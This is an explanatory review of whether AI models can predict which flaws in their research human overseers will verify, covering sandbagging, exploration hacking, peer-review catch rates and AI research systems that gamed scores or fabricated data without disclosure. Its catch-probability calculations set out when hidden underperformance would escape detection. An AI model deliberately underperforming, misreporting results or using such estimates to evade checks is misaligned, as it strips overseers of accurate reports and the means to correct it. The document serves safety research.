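# Can AI models predict which research outputs human overseers can verify?

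## What does it mean for a person to verify a research output?

AI systems built on large language models can now propose a question, write and run the code, analyse the numbers and draft the paper for a small research project. People still have to decide whether to believe the result. An *overseer*, or checker, is a person who decides whether a model's research output is sound, with or without help from software or AI. The output may be a paper, a piece of code, a table of results or a plan for the next experiment.

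*Verification* means establishing, with the time, expertise and evidence at hand, whether an output is correct and well done. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) divides this work into several tasks: finding the central claims, locating the evidence for each, recovering the assumptions (including unwritten ones), testing whether the evidence supports the claims, judging whether the methods suit the question, and keeping track of the limitations. A first impression of whether work is new or important is often quicker to form, since it can rest largely on the abstract and some knowledge of the field. Validity is slow to check because a paper presents a network of claims and evidence as linear prose. Ma points out that the author works out that structure once, while every new checker has to reconstruct it.

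When a model's research is poor, the model may have been unable to do better, or it may have been *sandbagging*, which means deliberately performing below its ability. To sandbag unnoticed, a model would need some idea of which flaws its overseers would spot. *Verifiability prediction* is this skill of forecasting whether a given checker would notice a flaw in a given output.

### One small study, from plan to claims

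In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) documented one AI-run study in unusual detail. Their system wrote three machine-learning papers with no human editing, and the team submitted them to a workshop at ICLR, a major conference in the field, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand. They then published the system's original plan, the paper with their comments in the margin, and what they found in the code.

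The study concerns a small neural network that reads an arithmetic expression such as "3+4" one symbol at a time and predicts its value. The system's idea was to discourage the network's internal state from changing much between symbols, in the hope that it would then cope better with combinations it had never met. In the paper, training minimises

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{main}} + \lambda L_{\text{comp}}, \qquad L_{\text{comp}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\lVert h_{t+1}-h_t\rVert^2$$

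where $L_{\text{main}}$ is the ordinary prediction error, $h_t$ is the network's hidden state (its running memory) after symbol $t$, $T$ is the length of the expression, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The paper's conclusion is negative: the penalty did not help, and sometimes it hurt.

The system had planned to test the penalty on SCAN and COGS, two standard datasets for this kind of generalisation, then on machine translation and on parsing English questions, and to compare it with rival methods such as meta-learning. The finished paper contains only the arithmetic experiments. Researchers commonly cut back their plans, often for good reasons, but an overseer who sees only the paper cannot know that this happened here.

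In the *code*, the penalty acted on the embeddings, the vectors into which the network first converts each input symbol, although the equation and the text suggest it acted on the hidden states. About 57% of the test set also overlapped with the training set. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a later account of the same work, explains that the program drew both sets at random from one generator and never checked for duplicates. A test set should contain examples the network has not seen, but here the network could have answered more than half correctly from memory alone.

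The *logs* record every run, including the abandoned ones. The system tries many variants of an experiment, has a language model pick the most promising, and continues from there, so the logs show how many attempts it took to produce a published figure. For this paper, Yamada and colleagues counted 8 experimental attempts and 24 write-ups, and kept one of each.

A careful reader could catch some problems in the results without looking at the code. The text gives the basic network's accuracy as about 84%, but the plot beside it stops near 40%. A later figure shows an improved network reaching 100%, but the text describes the two networks as similar.

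The remaining things to check are the *claims*. According to the manuscript, the test set consists of 200 expressions "not seen during training", which is false but reads like the description of a test set in any other paper. Two of the three workshop reviewers allowed the team to publish their reviews. Neither reviewer mentions the overlap or the embeddings, and one describes the penalty as acting on the hidden state, as it does in the equation. They asked for more intuition about why the penalty should work, and for other architectures and tasks, which are reasonable requests that a reviewer can make from the manuscript alone.

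### Doing, checking and noticing

Reviewers can miss a flaw even when the work is easy to do and easy to check. Keeping training and test data apart takes only a few lines of code, and a computer that has both lists can compare them in well under a second. The two published reviews still missed the overlap. It therefore helps to distinguish how hard a task is to do, how hard its result is to check in principle, and whether a particular checker will notice a flaw in practice.

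Even without the code, a reader could have become suspicious. Suppose the generator picks evenly among $N$ possible expressions. The share of test expressions that also turn up among 1,000 training examples is then, on average,

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right)^{1000}$$

That comes to about 57% with 1,200 possible expressions, and about 92% with only 400 (two single digits and one of four operators). The calculation takes a minute, but a reader has to think of doing it, and the manuscript contained a plain assurance that it was unnecessary.

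Formal mathematics has the opposite profile. A proof may take years to find, yet once someone has written it in a language such as Lean, a program can check every step mechanically. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, rank the ways of checking AI research and put such formal verifiers in the top tier, with human judgement and the opinions of other models in the lowest band. For a formal proof, being checkable in principle and getting caught in practice nearly coincide, because nobody has to be alert. (Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem the author meant.)

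Most machine-learning work falls somewhere in between. *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag* (Gasteiger, 2025) describes experiments in which Claude models underperformed on request at small machine-learning jobs. A typical job, by Anthropic's account, is to train a classifier that sorts book reviews by sentiment. Some jobs were scored on held-out test data and others were graded against a written rubric. The overseer can learn from a test score how good the classifier is, but not how good it could have been. A rubric grade also depends on what the grader notices. In March 2025, Gasteiger thought people would recognise the sandbagging often enough, if not every time.

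### Three cases

An overseer needs quite different things to resolve doubts about different kinds of work. Three cases cover much of the range.

Everything in a write-up may be correct, but a dataset, setting or method the researcher didn't try might have been a better choice. The only way to find out is to run the alternative with comparable care, and normally nobody, including the author, has done that. In the arithmetic study, the Sakana AI team suggested trying the penalty on the hidden states, but nobody ran that experiment, so the idea in the equation remains untested.

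An overseer can sometimes get indirect evidence from how the same system chooses across many runs. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, had The AI Scientist-v2 draft 1,000 research plans, each of which was supposed to pick four benchmarks (standard test datasets) out of twenty. The researchers had ranked the benchmarks by difficulty and hidden the ranking. When the prompt included the best known score on each benchmark, 47.1% of the choices fell in the easiest of five tiers, compared with 18.0% without those scores. It took hundreds of plans to reveal this lean towards easy benchmarks, because an overseer with a single plan sees only four reasonable datasets.

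The evidence needed to identify **a subtle flaw in an analysis**, such as the overlapping test set, usually exists. The raw data, the analysis script and a rerun would settle whether the author has interpreted the numbers correctly. The author has all of this, but outsiders have only what the author shares.

Luo and colleagues found another example when they deliberately flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in a test set, so that no legitimate method could be expected to score above 80% or 70%, respectively. The AI Scientist-v2 reported 100% in three of twenty runs and 97.48% in another. It had often replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it made up, and the resulting papers did not always disclose this. Luo and colleagues attribute this to a preference for quick routes to a high score, and they did not see the system peek at the test data. They could tell that the 100%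 scores were not legitimate because they had flipped the labels themselves, but an ordinary reader would have seen an excellent result.

Some branches of a program run only under particular conditions, such as when a value is missing or a job restarts after a crash. A software test runs the code on an input whose correct answer is known. If no test reaches a branch, the branch can be wrong even though every test passes, and the published numbers can still be correct if none of them depended on it. A coverage report, which lists the lines the tests have run, would show the gap. Checking whether the branch is correct requires a new test or a careful reading by someone who knows what the code should do. Anyone with the code and that knowledge could produce this evidence, but usually nobody has.

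Running without crashing is weak evidence that code is correct. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to AI research systems, lists code that runs successfully but implements the wrong algorithm among the major sources of error. The AI Scientist-v2 labelled an experiment "non-buggy" if the script finished and a model detected no problems in the plots. Code that applies a penalty to the wrong vectors can pass both checks. In a later account of the system, Yamada and colleagues concede that such errors can be hard to catch without manual inspection.

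### Verifiable by whom?

The workshop reviewers missed problems in the arithmetic paper that the team that built the system caught, because the team had the code and knew how their system tended to go wrong. A *checking budget* is the time, tools, data and expertise that a checker has available for one output. Calling an output "verifiable" means little without saying whose checking budget is meant.

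Let $p(f, o, c, b)$ be the chance that checker $c$, with budget $b$, notices flaw $f$ in output $o$. Verifiability prediction is an attempt to forecast this chance. The *catch rate* is an estimate of it made after checking, calculated as the share of flawed outputs, or of checks on one flawed output, in which the checker notices the flaw. If two out of ten reviewers find a planted error, the catch rate is 20% for reviewers of that kind with that much time. That rate can't be used to predict whether an eleventh reviewer who reruns the code would find the error.

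Luo and colleagues had a language model audit AI-run projects, half of which contained a methodological flaw. They changed only the evidence and measured the effect.

| Evidence given to the auditor | Flawed projects flagged | Sound projects flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper alone | 47.0% | 44.3% | 51.4% |
| Paper, logs and code | 78.3% | 30.0% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. For leaks between training and test data, the type of flaw in the arithmetic study, its accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80.0% when it also had the logs and code. The auditor was a program, so these percentages don't apply to people, but people's accuracy very plausibly depends on the evidence they have too. The column for sound projects also matters, because a checker who rejects everything catches every flaw, so the catch rate means little without the false alarm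 rate.

Outside checkers can often read a system's code but lack the records they need to repeat what it did. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working systems for automated research and found that 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds (the starting values for a program's random choices) or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

*AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) argues that a theorem, a causal analysis and a security claim call for different experts, so a person may check one claim in a paper well but not the next.

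The time a person has also limits what they can verify. *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post from the research organisation Arcadia Impact, describes runs in which four to six Claude agents work for about 16 hours and submit a couple of hundred findings. The agents' language gets harder to follow as the run goes on. At ten minutes each, 200 submissions would take a person more than 33 hours to read. After one run, a researcher who knew the task well reported that all the agents had stayed focused, but had missed that one of them spent part of its time gaming the score.

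Tools can give experts more time to check each solution. Nie and Ye (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built a filter that discards bad AI-generated solutions before an expert sees them. Compared with simple voting among models, it cut the number of invalid solutions that experts had to review by 46% on average, while wrongly rejecting good ones at the same low rate. A forecast of what an expert would miss without the filter could therefore be wrong once the expert has it, even for the same solutions.

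## Why would deliberate underperformance depend on predicting verification?

An overseer who can tell good work from bad can do more than reject the bad work. Developers improve language models partly by *reinforcement learning*: the model makes several attempts at a task, a person or a program scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the better-scoring ones become more likely. If the scores track quality, a model that holds back scores lower than it could, and each attempt in which it holds back a little less pulls it towards full effort. That suggests an argument:

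1. Where overseers can score a task accurately, they can train on the score, and the training tends to remove underperformance.
2. Sandbagging should therefore last only where scores are missing or wrong.
3. A model that is to go on sandbagging must tell those places apart from all the others, which takes verifiability prediction.

Most of the published debate concerns whether training really does remove underperformance on tasks that people can score.

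### The "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis

In *The "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis*, Carlsmith (2023) proposed that, with rare exceptions, if a model that is not wildly superhuman can do a task, and people can check whether it has done so, then they can get it to do the task with existing training techniques. He borrowed an example from the researcher Carl Shulman, in which a computer shows a blue banana only if someone has hacked it, and its owners don't know how to hack it. Suppose a model could hack this computer but would rather not. The owners can see whether the banana appears, so on this hypothesis they could probably train the model to make it appear.

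A task is "checkable" here if people can know it has been done, even if they couldn't do it themselves. Those people can be a large team with a lot of money and AI tools. Models trained to do today's checkable tasks can help people check harder ones, so the set of checkable tasks grows, which makes the hypothesis more powerful than it first looks. It would still not cover everything in research. If nobody can tell which ideas for making AI safe will work, developers can only train a model to produce ideas that look good to them.

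One argument for the hypothesis is that the ability is already in the model, and training only has to bring it out. Shulman contrasts this with a spy inside the Manhattan Project, who could cooperate just enough to keep his job because nobody was adjusting his brain slightly each time he was more helpful than he intended.

Against it, a score is useless for training if every attempt gets the same one. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, compares attempts at the same task and pushes the model towards or away from attempt $i$ in proportion to

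$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's score, $\bar r$ is the average score in the group and $\sigma_r$ is the spread. If the model fails to hack the computer every time, all the scores equal the average and there is no push in any direction. The owners can't supply a successful attempt either, because they don't know how to hack it.

Carlsmith therefore set out a weaker hypothesis, limited to tasks that people can already perform. On those tasks, developers can write a good solution and train the model to imitate it, even if the model has never produced one itself. A model with hidden aims would then have reason to underperform only on tasks people *cannot* do, since deliberate failure on other tasks could lead to corrective training that might change its aims as well as its answers. Carlsmith points out that such a model could often find it hard to tell which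 tasks people can do, especially if they have other AI systems to help them.

Carlsmith conceded that under this hypothesis, sandbagging is a strategic mistake for the model rather than something that training rules out. The protection would come from the model's uncertainty about what people can do and check, so it would weaken as models got better at predicting this. He was unsure whether the hypothesis is true.

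### What "capable" means

Commenters on the post objected that the hypothesis is either false, or true by definition, depending on what "capable" means. Suppose researchers spend $1,000 on fine-tuning a model (training it further on a particular task), reach a 50% success rate and conclude that it can't do the task reliably. Later someone spends $1 million and reaches 95%, or an expert reads the failed attempts and adds guidelines to the prompt, and the model succeeds. In either case, it is unclear whether the model was capable all along.

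If a model counts as capable only when a quick round of fine-tuning brings the ability out, the hypothesis that existing training can bring it out is true by definition. On a looser definition, cases like these refute the hypothesis even though no model was deliberately underperforming.

One fix proposed in the discussion is to compare what people can get the model to do with what it would achieve if it were trying to do the task for its own goals. Another is to count a model as capable if it would start doing the task after training on at most 1,000 good examples, real or hypothetical. People would then get a far larger budget to bring the ability out, perhaps 1% of the cost of the original training. Either version of the hypothesis could turn out to be false, so it isn't trivially true.

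But budgets limit *elicitation*, which is prompting or training meant to bring out a model's full ability. Spending 1% of the original training cost on each of 1,000 abilities would cost ten times as much as the original training. Most elicitation will be much cheaper than that, and cheap attempts often fail for reasons unrelated to sandbagging. So the argument about scores and training should be about what overseers actually score and train on, rather than what they could. A model could keep underperforming on a task that its developers could have fixed but never worked on.

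### When training fails to restore performance

Shlegeris and Stastny (2025), in Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, separate training on good examples from elsewhere, such as human experts, from training on the model's own attempts. Good examples come with something close to a guarantee. If they show skill at level $d$, and the model is able to imitate skill up to level $m$, then training brings its performance on similar tasks up to at least

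$$\min(d, m)$$

A model trained on a grandmaster's chess moves will play like a grandmaster if it can, so if it still plays worse, it probably wasn't that strong to begin with. A model that matches the grandmaster may still be hiding greater strength, because the examples don't train it to play any better than that. Human examples can also understate a model's ability if it could do better by working in a way that doesn't suit people.

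Some experimental evidence supports this. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and two partner organisations, studied models trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers measure what each model could really do. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every underperforming model, but training on tasks where the models were not underperforming didn't help. Every test had clear right answers, and Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with its own reasons to underperform may be harder to restore. Training on a correct demonstration sometimes improved honest models too, so a rise in performance did not prove deliberate underperformance.

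Good examples of long research tasks take a lot of work to produce, and for work beyond human ability they don't exist. Developers then depend on the model's own attempts, which the model can influence. In *exploration hacking*, a model strategically chooses what to try during training to affect how the training turns out. *When can we trust model evaluations?* (Hubinger, 2023) lists no exploration hacking as the key assumption behind any evaluation that relies on reinforcement learning. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that models trained to underperform could resist reinforcement learning on scored tasks, though fine-tuning on good examples quickly restored their performance.

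Underperformance can therefore last even when the scores are accurate, provided that overseers have no good examples to train on and the model reliably avoids producing any.

Shlegeris and Stastny think deliberate underperformance is easiest when the model already knows the high-scoring action and that action looks nothing like what it does instead. A memorised password meets both conditions, because a model is very unlikely to produce one by accident. Research tasks meet them less often, which makes underperforming harder. A model that doesn't know which of ten analyses would work best can't be sure of avoiding the best one, and if good and mediocre analyses resemble each other, training that favours the mediocre ones may make the good ones more likely too. Shlegeris and Stastny remain highly uncertain about the overall difficulty, which they expect to vary by domain.

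A model might also have to underperform extremely reliably. Greenblatt (2025), in Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking*, suggests that training on a few attempts where the model slips and performs well could undo the strategy. Reinforcing one good attempt might make the model hold back less in general, which would produce more good attempts to reinforce. The evidence for such a cascade is mixed. In earlier experiments on models trained to perform well only when given a password, Greenblatt and his collaborators found that training on demonstrations usually carried over well to other tasks. Reinforcement learning also worked reasonably fast, but more slowly than one would expect from a rapid cascade.

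Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026), in *A Conceptual Framework for Reasoning about Exploration Hacking*, list five conditions for reinforcement learning to remove a behaviour. The training tasks must prompt the behaviour, the model must sometimes depart from it, the departure must change the score, the change in score must alter the model, and the alteration must carry over to other tasks. If any condition fails, the behaviour survives, and noisy scores or badly chosen tasks can cause this without any strategy on the model's part. In their experiments, models often slipped out of underperforming and lost reward when they did underperform, yet the underperformance persisted because improvement on one set of questions stopped spreading to the rest. Poor work may therefore survive training even when overseers catch it and train against it, and even when the model has not predicted what they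 can verify.

### The condition for automated research

Gasteiger applied the argument to models that do research. For sandbagging to last, a model would have to confine it to tasks that are truly hard to oversee, because developers could train away any sandbagging they could systematically detect. The model would also have to sandbag consistently across similar tasks, since overseers can compare its work on them, and lower the quality smoothly enough to avoid conspicuous drops.

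A task can be easier to oversee than it seems. A model that planned only around the arithmetic paper's reviewers would have treated the overlapping test set as a safe flaw, and the team with the code would have proved that judgment wrong. The model would need to predict the chance that anyone who ever checks the output will notice the flaw, including people who check it later with better tools.

Some useful checks for deliberate underperformance don't require an overseer to find the flaw in an output. Greenblatt suggests looking for abilities that improve and then decline as models get larger, and for tasks where a model does unexpectedly worse than on similar ones. Developers could also give a model the same task twice, described once as safety research and once as research on making models more capable. A large difference in quality would be a warning sign even if each output looked fine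 on its own.

### How low the catch rate must be

Suppose a flawed output is worth a gain $g$ to the model if nobody notices the flaw and costs it $c$ if somebody does. With catch probability $p$, underperforming pays on average only if

$$(1-p)\,g - p\,c > 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p < \frac{g}{g+c}$$

If a model would lose as much from being caught as it would gain from an unnoticed flaw, deliberate underperformance benefits it on average when the chance of being caught is below 50%. If the loss is 99 times the gain, the chance has to be below 1%. Nobody knows the true ratio for any model, but it could be large because each unnoticed flaw spoils one output, while being caught once could lead to retraining that ends the underperformance altogether.

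The chance of a catch also builds up. If a model produces $n$ flawed outputs and overseers catch each one independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one catch is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Catch probability per output | 10 flawed outputs | 100 flawed outputs | 1,000 flawed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | about 10% | 63% |

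If the first catch ends the practice, a model produces an average of $(1-p)/p$ undetected flawed outputs before then. At a catch probability of 1%, that is 99 outputs, whose combined gain exactly offsets a loss of $99g$ from being caught. The average is 49 outputs at 2% and 999 at 0.1%.

With stakes like these, a model would have to tell a 2% risk of being caught from a 0.1% risk, which is much harder than knowing that reviewers catch some flaws often and others rarely. It would learn the difference slowly from experience. If the true risk is 2%, 100 flawed outputs will still all go uncaught about 13% of the time, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence that the risk is lower.

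A few bad guesses can also greatly raise the chance of being caught, even when most guesses are good. If 98 flaws each have a 0.1% chance of being noticed, the chance that overseers catch at least one is about 9%. Adding two flaws that the model wrongly believes are just as safe, but that overseers catch half the time, raises that chance to 77%. The same applies to Carlsmith's point about what people can do. If a model judges 14 tasks separately and is 95% sure each time that no human could do the task, it has roughly even odds of being wrong at least once.

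All of this assumes catches are independent, but they often won't be. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that human reviewers share systematic biases. Suppose only one overseer in ten knows to look for a certain kind of flaw and catches it 20% of the time, while the others never do. The average catch rate is still 2%, but if one randomly chosen overseer checks all 100 outputs, the chance of at least one catch is about 10% instead of 87%.

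The average number of catches is two in both cases, but in the correlated case they come rarely and about twenty at a time. That is better for a sandbagging model if one discovery does it as much harm as twenty, but not obviously better if twenty similar flaws would look deliberate when a single flaw would look accidental. An overseer who finds one flaw may also recheck older work, which would raise the chance of catching flaws in everything already submitted.

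Overseers could also take a caught flaw for an honest mistake. Let $m$ be the share of catches that lead to the full cost $c$, and suppose the others cost the model nothing beyond the lost gain. The threshold becomes

$$p < \frac{g}{g+mc}$$

With $c = 99g$ and $m = 10\%$, the catch probability the model can tolerate rises from 1% to about 9%. A low $m$ seems realistic for an isolated flaw, since careful human researchers also make mistakes, but less realistic for the fifth flaw of the same kind.

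A model gains less from making deliberate mistakes look innocent if overseers use their judgements in training. A low score discourages poor work whether or not anyone suspects a motive, so the model would avoid an investigation but still be corrected. Developers may train the behaviour out and, as Greenblatt notes, still not know whether it was deliberate.

### Where prediction matters less

If overseers would catch only 0.5% of flaws of any kind, and the threshold is 1%, a model could underperform everywhere without sorting its outputs. Some research comes close to this. Bowkis and colleagues describe "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their examples include deciding how much an experiment on a small, safe model reveals about a more capable one, and combining many pieces of evidence that share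 assumptions into a single estimate of risk. On such work, a model might only need to recognise what kind of task it has, which is much simpler than predicting whether a particular checker will notice a particular flaw.

Mistakes of judgement do often come out later, when other people build on the work. Physicists widely accepted a light-carrying aether in the nineteenth century, until experiments and a better theory forced them to drop it. The catch probability over twenty years can thus be much higher than the probability at review. Bowkis and colleagues argue that research on AI safety can't count on this, because the event that exposes an overoptimistic assessment may be the release of a dangerous model. (They also argue that training on human approval can concentrate errors where reviewers miss them with no deliberate underperformance at all.)

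However, few projects consist entirely of fuzzy tasks. In the arithmetic study, the test-set overlap was a matter of fact, while dropping the planned datasets was a judgement call that an overseer could dispute but not refute. A model that treated the whole project as hard to oversee would have been wrong about the overlap. The cruder skill of judging a project as a whole is enough only if every part the model might deliberately do badly is hard to check.

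To benefit from accurate forecasts, a model would also need control over its own performance. It would have to do somewhat worse work on the chosen tasks and normal work on the rest, and do so consistently across separate runs in which it may not remember its earlier choices. If it failed to underperform on 1% of the chosen tasks, there would be a 63% chance of at least one full-quality attempt in 100 related tasks. Developers who recognised that attempt could use it as a training example, and one good example was enough in the experiments by Taylor and colleagues.

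A model would find it even harder to control its underperformance if developers used several different models. Greenblatt points out that if developers gave them the same tasks and trained all of them on the best attempt any of them produced, the models would have to agree on exactly where to hold back, and agree again each time training moved that boundary.

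## Which errors in research do human checkers miss?

When experimenters plant errors in medical papers, a typical reviewer reports between a quarter and a third of them. If the penalty for a caught flaw were 99 times the reward for a hidden one, a model would lose on average by including flaws that reviewers catch even 2% of the time, so it would lose heavily on errors like these. But an average near 30% can include some errors that most reviewers report and others that hardly any do. It also excludes poor choices that don't appear in the paper.

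### Errors planted in manuscripts

In 1998, Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, then sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), which includes a survey of the evidence on peer review, reports that about 16% of the reviewers found none. The team mainly wanted to know whether anonymity affects reviews, but neither hiding the authors' names from some reviewers nor asking some to sign their reports detectably changed the number of weaknesses found.

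Schroter, Black and colleagues analysed a larger trial at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008). The trial enrolled 607 reviewers and sent them the same three papers over time, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. On average, they found 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Not everybody reviewed every paper, and *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on peer review and predatory publishers, reports that between 418 and 522 did each review.

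The reviewers were best at spotting biased randomisation, a fault in the way a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Reviewers may have rejected papers because they found serious faults, or they may have looked harder for faults in papers they already disliked. These figures can't separate the two explanations. Schroter and colleagues warn editors in particular not to rely on reviewers to find errors related to a study's context.

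Reviewers can also miss conclusions that the results don't support. Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, sent a made-up manuscript full of errors to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. Of the 203 who reviewed it, 68% did not realise that its results did not support its conclusions.

A paper's result can affect how many errors people find in it. Science News' *Journal bias* describes an experiment in which the orthopaedic surgeon Leopold and his team wrote two versions of a manuscript that differed only in whether the treatment worked. Each version contained five subtle errors, of the same kinds in both. The 210 people who reviewed the manuscript for two orthopaedic journals found an average of 0.85 errors in the version that reported no difference between treatments and 0.41 in the positive one. They also scored the methods section higher in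 the positive version, although its wording was identical in both.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Errors planted | Average found | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity experiment, 1998 | 221 | 8 | 2.0 | 25% |
| *BMJ* trial, first paper | 418 to 522 per paper | 9 major | 2.58 | 29% |
| *BMJ* trial, second paper | as above | 9 major | 2.71 | 30% |
| *BMJ* trial, third paper | as above | 9 major | 3.0 | 33% |
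| Orthopaedic journals, no difference | 210 for both versions | 5 | 0.85 | 17% |
| Orthopaedic journals, positive result | as above | 5 | 0.41 | 8% |

These rates cover only the errors reviewers wrote down, and reviewers may have noticed more. Someone who has found a fatal flaw may not bother to list the rest. Without false alarm rates, the averages also can't show whether the reviewers who caught the most errors were better at finding them or just more critical.

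A glaring error might draw attention away from a subtle one. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests this on AI reviewers reading astrophysics and machine-learning papers with four planted errors per copy. The reviewers caught an error 4.9 percentage points less often when the worst of the other three was blatant than when it was only clear. The 95% interval runs from 11.8 points less often to 1.2 points more often, so this could be chance. Human checkers may be easier to distract than AI reviewers.

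### Missing information and surviving mistakes

Reviewers seem to have more trouble noticing missing information that a paper should include. The clearest evidence so far comes from a test of AI reviewers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several language models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted something.

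Litvak edited one paper to remove the statements that its authors had registered their plans in advance and reported every measure they took. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the authors measured many things and reported only what worked. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would ask about this, but he didn't test that on people. He used a language model to match the reviewers' comments to the planted errors and checked only some of the matches himself, so the exact scores are a little uncertain.

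Evidence about people supports the same conclusion. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of randomised trials in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the deficiencies in reporting. That is lower than the detection rates in the *BMJ* trial, but the two studies differ too much to compare directly.

Missing information is easier to spot when the checker has a list of what should be there. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* describes a test on 120 reports of randomised trials. Early-career researchers who were given training and an online tool based on CONSORT, a standard checklist for such reports, detected inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process. Junior overseers can therefore do better than more senior people at this task.

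Planted errors may differ from the ones researchers make by accident. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) looked for accidental errors in 2,500 published AI papers from the conferences NeurIPS and ICLR and the journal TMLR. They built a checker on the language model GPT-5 and told it to flag only objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and tables that contradict the text. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers.

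The researchers then examined all 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83%. In a separate test, the checker found 60% of 90 errors that they had planted in their own papers. Taken together, these figures imply that the average paper contains about

$$\frac{4.66 \times 0.832}{0.60} \approx 6.5$$

objective mistakes. This is only a rough estimate, because the 60 papers all had at least one flag for a potentially serious mistake, and natural errors may be harder to find than planted ones.

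All these papers had passed peer review, but the reviewers didn't necessarily overlook every mistake. They may have noticed a wrong cross-reference and decided not to mention it, and authors sometimes add new errors while revising. The human annotators judged most of the 263 confirmed mistakes to be minor and 86 to be potentially substantive, meaning that they might change a result, alter its interpretation or confuse a typical reader. The AI checker put 76 in that group, and the two agreed on only 62, so it isn't always clear how much a confirmed mistake matters.

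One of the serious errors was in a paper on word embeddings, which gave a dataset's size as 30 million pairs and reported using the first 15 million. The dataset actually held about 0.3 million. The error is obvious to a reader who knows the dataset, but nothing in the sentence looks odd to anyone else, so how often reviewers caught it would depend almost entirely on who they were.

### Choices and the results nobody sees

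In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams of researchers analysed the same football data to find out whether referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant difference in that direction, and nine didn't. Estimates of dark-skinned players' odds of getting a red card ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times those of light-skinned players. The teams used different statistical models and, between them, adjusted for 21 different combinations of other variables.

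A reader would normally see just one of those 29 analyses. If two readers each picked a different team's report at random, the chance that the reports would disagree about statistical significance is

$$2\times\frac{20}{29}\times\frac{9}{28}\approx 44\%$$

Reading more carefully would not obviously have helped. The analysts rated the quality of one another's methods, but neither these ratings nor the analysts' expertise or prior beliefs accounted for the differences in the results.

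In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) asked 70 teams to test the same nine hypotheses on the same brain scans. No two teams processed the data in the same way, and on average 20% of teams disagreed with the majority on a given hypothesis.

*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (Breznau et al., 2022) describes an experiment in which 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Roughly a quarter of the teams' statistical models showed a clear reduction, a sixth showed a clear increase and the rest showed neither. The organisers recorded every decision they could identify in each team's work, but more than 95% of the variation in the numerical results remained unexplained. An overseer with only one paper has less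 information than the organisers had, and so is unlikely to guess how the result would change under another reasonable analysis.

If nobody ran an analysis, its result doesn't exist, so a reviewer can't find it even with full access to the code and logs. The untried version of the penalty in the arithmetic study is an example. A reviewer who knows the field can make an informed guess about the result, which is why reviewers so often ask for another baseline or dataset, but somebody still has to run the analysis. Many-analyst studies are useful because other teams ran the alternatives.

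But if the researcher tried an alternative and left it out, the missing result is in the logs, and its absence from the paper can make the published result misleading. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn simulated a researcher studying an effect that doesn't exist. He can choose between two outcome measures, add participants if the first result is disappointing, adjust for gender or not, and drop one of three experimental conditions. With these common options, called *researcher degrees of freedom*, he gets a statistically significant result about 61% of the time, when the accepted rate of false positives is 5%.

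The same arithmetic applies to repeated attempts. If a researcher makes $k$ independent attempts to find an effect that isn't there, the chance of at least one false positive is $1-0.95^k$, which is 34% for eight attempts and 64% for twenty. A reader who sees only the successful attempt can't correct for the number of attempts.

*Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* cites COMPARE, a project that checked 67 recent trials in five leading medical journals against their protocols, the documents that set out in advance what a trial will measure. In 58 of them (86%), the published outcomes differed from the planned ones. Some of those changes were presumably reasonable, but they got through review even though comparing each paper with its protocol was enough to reveal them.

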